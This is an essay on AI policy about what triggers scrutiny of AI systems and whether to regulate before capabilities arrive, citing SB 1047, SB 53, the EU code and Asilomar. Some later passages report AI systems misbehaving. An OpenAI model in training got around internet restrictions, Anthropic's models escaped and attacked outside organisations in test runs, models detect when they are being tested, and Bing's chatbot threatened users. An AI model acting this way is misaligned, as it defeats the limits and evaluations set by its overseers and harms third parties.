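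Birkland also admits that nobody can know how strongly an event focused attention until its effects are visible, which makes it easy to credit a scandal with any law that follows. His own work looks at the two years after an event. The increase in laws on political deepfakes falls within two years of the fake Biden calls of January 2024, with 11 more states having such laws in July 2025 than in June 2024. But the calls can't explain why 16 more states had laws on sexual deepfakes over the same period.

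Some evidence suggests that officials seldom cite scandals when they write about AI. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, coded 63 federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020, most of them from executive agencies. Forty mentioned a technical, economic or geopolitical event, and only ten mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster. Events of the first kind made up nearly 96% of all those cited, although biased face recognition, wrongful arrests and self-driving car crashes were in the news in those years.

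*Bridging the Gap* (2021) instead credits high-profile incidents with several shifts in policy. Its examples include British visa algorithms, an American law on AI in job interviews, and California's bot law. The two findings are compatible, because officials writing a national strategy have reason to focus on growth and China, while a legislator drafting a narrow bill usually starts from a complaint. Schiff also did all the coding alone, and the documents leave out hearings and most lobbying.

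*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared 4.9 million public tweets about AI with 1,477 from members of Congress between 2017 and 2019. When the public tweeted more about AI in general or its economic side, Congress tended to follow, but this was not true of ethics. Ethics still featured in 28% of the politicians' tweets, compared with only 5% of the public's, so their interest in it seems to have come from somewhere else.

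Public attention also fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, demands a solution, realises what it would cost and loses interest. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this on 2,071 changes to the structure of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982. Activity came in waves, but in the five policy areas where both sides of a peak could be compared, it was on average 66% higher after the peak than before, partly because a new agency keeps working after the public loses interest.

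Congress's interest in AI has followed that curve so far, since it heard fewer witnesses in 2025 than in 2023 but still far more than in 2022. But three years is short compared with the decades that Peters and Hogwood compared. AI also keeps changing, so some of the later hearings may be about new problems rather than lingering alarm about old ones.

### Capability, scale or scandal?

The same dates fit at least three explanations. Capability may cause scrutiny directly, as the claim implies. People may instead be responding to how many customers a product has and how much its maker earns. Or scandals may prompt most of the scrutiny, with capability only making the scandals possible. These explanations are hard to separate because a better product usually attracts more users, and more users lead to more scandals.

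ChatGPT's release comes close to a natural experiment, because capability barely changed while the number of users rose enormously, and the hearings followed. This supports the view that scrutiny follows scale of use. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Jan Leike of OpenAI calls ChatGPT "not a fundamentally more capable model" than its predecessors and says developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year. John Schulman, also of OpenAI, adds that standard tests showed little difference, but that the chatbot was easier to use. A defender of the capability reading could reply that holding a useful conversation is itself a capability, and that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to do it better.

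Clearview provides a similar test of the effect of scandal. Class actions began soon after *The New York Times* brought the company to public attention in January 2020, though neither its software nor its list of customers had suddenly changed. The Grok affair is less useful as a test. Software could produce a fake nude of a woman from a single photograph by 2019, and the EU banned such tools only after the scandal, but X had also just made one available to its users, so the effect of the scandal is hard to separate from the effect of scale.

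Capable systems that hardly anyone used should be the best test of the capability reading. In an interview on KUNC (2023), the journalist Kashmir Hill recounts that Google had built a face search tool by 2011, when its former chief executive Eric Schmidt said the company had decided to hold it back as too dangerous. Hill says in WHYY's *Face Recognition and What it Means for Our Privacy* that Facebook had built one too. So the technology to identify a stranger existed, and Schmidt had told people about it, years before anyone sued over such a tool. Similarly, no author sued over GPT-3 while customers still had to join a waiting list to use it.

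A system doesn't have to be very capable to attract scrutiny. GPT-2 alarmed its makers, although Fortune (2025) describes it as not particularly capable compared with the model that powered ChatGPT. London's police were criticised for using face recognition that mostly flagged the wrong people. The Google example suggests that high capability isn't sufficient to attract scrutiny either.

Money is the weakest part of the argument that scale brings scrutiny, since Ross and Clearview had little money and still ended up in court. The number of users explains scrutiny much better, particularly hearings. Scandal probably matters more for specific laws, but it doesn't easily explain what happened in Britain. Cheung (2025) finds in *Generative AI, generating crisis* that the British government changed its approach to AI after the releases of 2022 and 2023 because it perceived a future threat to humanity,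 one with no identifiable victim.

Eight cases are too few to settle the question, and they are not all independent. Five concern language models, and three of those share almost the same capability dates, so the table covers about four separate technologies. The cases were also included because they became famous, so the table omits capabilities that upset no one and warnings about machines that nobody built. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and Europe, where campaigners can sue and journalists can publish what they find.

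A fairer test would select AI systems from the technical record before looking at what anyone said about them. Researchers could list every system that passed a stated level of accuracy in a given period, then record its users, its maker's income and any reported harm for each year. They could then compare excellent systems that had few users with mediocre ones that had many. If capability drives scrutiny, the excellent systems should get more of it. If scale drives it, the mediocre ones should get more. If scandal drives it, both groups should get little scrutiny until someone reports harm.

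## Preparing rules before a capability arrives

Legislators can wait for reports of harm when somebody can repair most of the damage afterwards. Facebook deleted its face templates, and Anthropic paid authors for the books it had pirated. But if someone releases an engineered virus, no later law can reverse the release. AI models that anyone can download present a smaller version of the same problem because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, developers cannot recall them. A rule on releasing such a model is useful only if it exists before the release.

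In five of the seven cases with a capability date, the first rule on the main harm came after the technology was available or hasn't been written yet. The main argument for writing rules early is that the same delay by legislators would have far worse results if the harm were irreversible. This argument assumes that someone can write a useful rule for a capability that doesn't exist yet, which many people doubt.

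### The option to wait

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, uses an idea from finance to explain why legislators should hesitate. A company that can build a factory now or later has what economists call a real option. The option is valuable because the company may learn in the meantime that it doesn't want the factory. A legislature gives up a similar option when it passes a statute, so the statute's benefits should exceed its costs by at least the value of that option.

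Rinehart adds that waiting doesn't leave people unprotected. More than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already apply to AI, and regulators can use their existing powers over consumer fraud and unsafe products.

Passing a law early limits a legislature's later choices only if the law is hard to repeal. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that statutes usually are, because businesses reorganise around them and some people come to depend on them. A large state's mistakes can also spread to other states. California's furniture flammability rule became a national standard in practice, and manufacturers met it with flame retardants that may be toxic. Dickinson and Frazier would rather leave most AI harms to the common law, which judges adapt one case at a time.

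The common law helps much less with irreversible harm. Courts mostly award damages after the event, and no AI company could pay for a pandemic. Dickinson and Frazier partly accept this, since they would allow narrow, temporary statutes for new risks that affect society as a whole. Rinehart answers that detecting existential risks matters more than preventing them. That is reasonable if people have time to respond after detecting the danger, but with a fast-spreading virus they may not.

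### Boilers, meat and red flags

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the *Washington University Law Review*, looks for lessons in older laws. In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed an inspection law that year without defining what counted as safe. Local judges appointed the inspectors, but most people who understood boilers had a financial interest in them, so some inspectors had doubtful credentials. Congress wrote stricter rules in 1852, only 33 days after another wreck. In 1865 the overloaded *Sultana*, which had a badly repaired boiler, exploded and killed more than 1,700 people. Congress did not create a national inspection service until 1871.

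The note's second example is the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, which required manufacturers to list ingredients truthfully but let them keep claiming that their medicines cured cancer.

The third is Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, known as the Red Flag Act. It required someone to carry a red flag on foot at least 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, and it set a speed limit of four miles an hour, or two in towns. Members of Parliament were thinking of steam engines that weighed 12 to 14 tons, but the law also covered the light motor cars of the 1890s. Parliament scrapped these restrictions in 1896, and some commentators blame them for Britain losing its early lead in cars.

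Only the Red Flag Act is much of an argument against acting early, and even it was a response to engines that had already killed people. It shows how long a mistake can last, since Parliament took 31 years to correct it. Congress regulated boilers 31 years after Robert Fulton's steamboat travelled up the Hudson, and the food law followed press exposés. Those two examples suggest that legislators who act in a hurry after a disaster can also write vague or badly aimed laws.

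The note compares these laws with California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to assess the models' risks and be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Computing gets cheaper every year, so the cost condition would have exempted more and more models. According to one projection in the note, the cost of 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At that price, a developer could use three times the bill's compute threshold and still be exempt.

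An early version of SB 1047 also covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the compute limit, but legislators removed that clause under pressure from the industry. The drafters had already foreseen more efficient models, so waiting for more knowledge wouldn't have fixed this part of the bill.

### What waiting is worth

An invented example shows when it is better to wait before regulating. A new AI capability has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and everyone will know in two years whether it is. If it is dangerous and unregulated, it does $10 billion of harm a year. A rule would prevent all of this harm but cost $2 billion a year. The table gives the expected total cost over 50 years, without discounting later years.

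| | Wait two years | Act now, repeal after two years if harmless | Act now, stuck with the rule for 31 years if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later rule stops the harm | $11.6 billion | $13.6 billion | $65.8 billion |
| A later rule cannot stop the harm | $50 billion | $13.6 billion | $65.8 billion |

In the first row, waiting carries a 10% chance of two years of harm followed by 48 years of paying for the rule, for an expected cost of 0.1 × ($20 billion + $96 billion) = $11.6 billion. Acting now costs $4 billion if the capability is harmless and $100 billion if it is dangerous, for an expected cost of $13.6 billion. Waiting is slightly cheaper, as Rinehart would predict.

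In the second row, the yearly harm is the same, but once it begins it continues for all 50 years. Waiting then costs 0.1 × $500 billion = $50 billion, nearly four times as much as acting early. The probability at which early action becomes worthwhile falls from 20% to about 1%.

The last column supports Dickinson and Frazier. If legislators can't repeal an unnecessary rule for 31 years, as with the Red Flag Act, waiting is cheaper even when the harm is irreversible. But if the harm were $100 billion a year, waiting would cost $500 billion and the early rule would still cost $65.8 billion.

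So the case for acting early depends on whether legislators can undo the rule and whether they can undo the harm. Dickinson and Frazier suggest a sunset clause, under which a statute expires unless legislators renew it. In the example, a two-year sunset clause would save $52.2 billion. They doubt that American legislators will use sunset clauses much, because revisiting a law takes work and can look like backtracking.

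### How much evidence is enough?

Legislators may still not know after two years whether the capability is dangerous, although the example assumes they will. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More time won't necessarily bring better evidence. Models now more often detect when someone is testing them, so tests before release can miss dangerous abilities.

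Newsom wrote in his veto that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding too much evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023. Researchers also know least about disasters that haven't happened yet. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

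Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to pass process rules, which produce information and usually cost much less.

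They list 15 such rules, including registration of large models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine of these in full and five in part. The United States and Britain each had only one in full, a government institute for studying AI.

Casper and colleagues also compare some calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. They point out that five of the seventeen researchers who signed a 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed ties to AI companies. Those five should have disclosed them, but the comparison goes too far. Tobacco companies cast doubt on evidence that smoking was already killing people. In 2024, nobody inside or outside the AI companies had good evidence about whether a chatbot could help a beginner make a biological weapon.

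Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the 2024 article, later helped write the study that Newsom had commissioned around the time of the veto. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that evidence should include predictions, simulations and historical cases as well as observed harm. They write that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. Predictions about AI are less well grounded than this comparison suggests, because physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear fission and nobody has an equivalent theory of what a language model will enable people to do.

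Their recommendations still overlap with most of Casper and colleagues' list. Both groups want developers to disclose more, outsiders to test models, and someone to collect reports of harm. They disagree much less about these process rules than you might expect from the argument over evidence. The harder dispute is about substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing a model that might be dangerous.

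The evidence on biology shows why that dispute is hard to settle, since a legislature would have seen a somewhat different danger depending on when it held hearings. Bommasani and colleagues found that evidence of weapons risks had grown even in the three months between their draft and their final report of June 2025. In February 2026, a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit to beginners from mid-2025 models.

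### Turning companies' promises into law

A year after the veto, in September 2025, Newsom signed California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and makes part of the companies' safety frameworks compulsory. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework.

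The law lets a developer decide most of what goes in its framework. It penalizes a developer for breaking a promise but not for making a weak one, which gives lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so in February 2026 Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without breaking the law. A $1 million penalty is also very little to a company that could afford a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

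New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also makes large developers publish frameworks. It takes effect in January 2027.

The EU's code of practice is more demanding. Companies that sign its safety chapter have to divide each major risk into tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that their model hasn't reached. They must also estimate when they will reach the next tier. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory has to assess. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework, but because it signed the code, it has to assess this closely related risk.

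Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign has to find another way to show the Commission that it complies.

California's year of delay is a rough test of Rinehart's argument. The state got an expert study and then a law, SB 53, that fixed the worst flaw in SB 1047's threshold, which would have stopped covering models as training got cheaper. But SB 53 also dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. Waiting seems to have done little harm, since no catastrophe happened in the meantime, but one uneventful year can't show that it was wise, because even in the invented example nothing goes wrong nine times out of ten.

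### Counting operations

A compute threshold has one big advantage for rules written in advance, which is that a developer can calculate the figure before training starts. For most language models, the formula is roughly:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its training therefore took about 3 × 10^23 operations, or 0.3% of California's threshold. Developers can make this calculation before they train a model, but they can test for dangerous abilities only once the model exists.

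Critics think such thresholds can cover too many models and still miss dangerous ones. Dickinson and Frazier expect ordinary models to pass 10^26 operations soon, so rules meant for a few exceptional models would cover most of the industry. According to the Washington University note, a small model trained only on material about biological weapons might be dangerous while staying far below any threshold.

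Both criticisms are right, and the second is getting stronger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers increasingly improve models after the initial training, partly by letting them use more computing power to answer each question. California counts later rounds of training towards its threshold but not the computing power a model uses to answer questions. Two models on the same side of the threshold can therefore differ greatly in capability.

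How much a badly placed threshold matters depends on what happens to a developer that crosses it. Casper and colleagues argue that if the developer only has to register its model, the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. If crossing the threshold meant a ban, the same error could stop a harmless product, so Casper and colleagues would want the benefits and drawbacks weighed carefully first. This is a good defence against the complaint that thresholds cover too many models, but it doesn't help with dangerous models that stay below the threshold.

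Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a measure that suits the rule's purpose. For example, the number of users may be a better guide to a product's effect on society than the number of operations used in training. They also want legislators to be able to change both the measure and the threshold. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027, but not lower the $100 million training cost threshold.

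### Reports and inspectors

Incident reporting doesn't require anyone to predict which harm will come first. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York will allow 72 hours. The EU's code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

These rules only work if somebody notices the incident. Anthropic learned of its models' attacks on outside organisations by reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. Two of the affected companies didn't know about the attacks until Anthropic told them, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. A developer that didn't search its records would have had nothing to report. Reports also come too late to prevent the first irreversible disaster, although a series of near misses might warn people that one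 is coming.

Government institutes in Britain and the United States test new models for problems before release, by agreement with the developers, and some of their findings lead companies to strengthen their safeguards. But neither institute can block a release, and a developer can limit what it shows them or how long they have to test. The institutes also have the same hiring problem as steamboat inspection, because the people who best understand the newest models can earn far more by building them.

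In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes closer inspection, with outside evaluators working inside each company with much the same access as employees (Amodei, 2026). He reports that Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily. The Washington University note describes a similar arrangement at American nuclear plants, where resident inspectors have offices on site but report to a regional administrator elsewhere. Anthropic's evaluators have no equivalent of the nuclear regulator, which can shut a plant down, so their influence depends on the company listening to them or on what they are free to publish.

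### Powers in reserve

A legislature can also grant a power now that officials can use only after a specified trigger. Dickinson and Frazier call one version of this a sunrise clause, which delays a statute until stated conditions are met. They suggest conditions such as a regulator having enough experts, but legislators could use an AI capability instead. For example, a law could let officials halt sales of a model once two independent laboratories have found that it gives beginners substantial help with a biological weapon.

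A law that gives officials a power to use only once a danger is real would keep most of the benefit of waiting, since nobody would have to comply with the rule before then. It would also get the slowest step, agreeing on the law, done in advance. The EU took 31 months to agree on the AI Act, whereas officials who already had the power might act within weeks.

It is hard to determine when a rule prepared in advance should take effect. Anthropic found its own thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected, and a company about to lose a product would dispute the test results in court. If officials decide when the condition has been met, they can act faster, but they can also ignore the danger or use the power for something else. Nobody can test the rule beforehand, either.

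The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets American presidents require information from industry for national defence. In October 2023 President Biden used it in an executive order that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Biden's order was repealed before there was much chance to see whether it worked. Epoch AI estimates that one of the first models to pass 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, which came out a month after the repeal. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reports regular but hadn't finished it, and Casper and colleagues expected that the repeal might stall it permanently. Nobody knows whether the reports would have caught a dangerous model or just been filed away.

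The executive order didn't last long enough to be tested, though critics of early rules usually worry that they last too long. It ended early partly because a president can cancel an executive order with a signature, and partly because a rule against a harm that hasn't happened has no victims to defend it. By contrast, thousands of claimants and their lawyers supported the Illinois biometric law by the time businesses tried to weaken it, and the legislature kept its main principle.

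### The biologists who stopped

Recombinant DNA is the best-known case in which restraint came first. Although nobody had been hurt, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in July 1974 asking researchers everywhere to put off certain gene-splicing experiments, such as those that might make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or give them genes from cancer viruses. The following February, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. For some experiments, researchers had to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory.

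The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976 and required the laboratories it funded to follow them. Human insulin, the first medicine made with the technique, reached the market in 1982, six years after the guidelines.

The guidelines were also easy to undo. Experiments went on without the feared accidents, and the NIH began relaxing the rules within three years. By the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. This matches the middle column of the invented example, where legislators act early and repeal the rule if the danger turns out to be small. The biologists may have been lucky, and nobody knows whether the precautions prevented any accidents.

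AI developers would find the Asilomar approach hard to copy. In 1975 most of the researchers worked at universities and depended on public money, so one agency could enforce the rules by controlling grants. Companies pay for the largest AI models themselves, and they had invested heavily before anyone proposed a halt. Berg wrote in 2008 that even in biology, a meeting like Asilomar would be less likely to succeed now that many scientists worked for companies.

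The biologists also knew which experiments worried them, and could postpone those while continuing with the rest. A developer training a general-purpose model often finds out what it can do only afterwards, so there is no separate dangerous experiment to postpone. The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons off the agenda and tried to prevent accidents by careful scientists, which is easier than preventing deliberate misuse by customers.

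### Two pauses in 2026

AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026, on a much smaller scale. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got around the company's restrictions on internet access. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them that involved outside tools. ChatGPT stayed online. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

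OpenAI had written down beforehand why it considered the training safe, assuming among other things that the model couldn't reach the live internet. It learned that this assumption was false only through a fairly minor incident, after which it could hardly argue that the rest of its reasoning still held. A written argument of this kind is called a safety case, and it serves part of the purpose of an if-then commitment. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documents should be required before this kind of training continues on any of the most advanced models.

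On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He explained that the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

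This is closer to what supporters of early rules want, but it still came after a warning. Anthropic had disclosed its own models' escapes only a few months earlier and had moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work in response. The condition for restarting is also harder for outsiders to check, because Anthropic has to satisfy itself that its security and alignment are good enough, whereas OpenAI had to show that it had closed a particular gap and tested the system again.

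The length of the pauses reflects competition as well as safety. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can pause for 11 days or six weeks and stay close to its competitors. If a safety problem took a year to solve, a company that paused alone would probably fall behind. Anthropic's current policy no longer commits it to pausing alone.

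Both companies say they want governments to solve this problem. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks for basic safeguards now and stronger ones as capabilities develop. Amodei's proposals for legislation include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

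An older case also gives reason to be careful with such requests. The largest American meatpackers supported federal inspection in 1906, once it seemed likely to restore their customers' confidence and taxpayers were going to pay for it. Smaller firms found compliance harder. AI companies may likewise ask for rules that suit them, and Rinehart notes that firms often seek regulation to reduce their legal risk. But a speed limit would also slow the companies proposing it, and only a government could apply it to all of their competitors.
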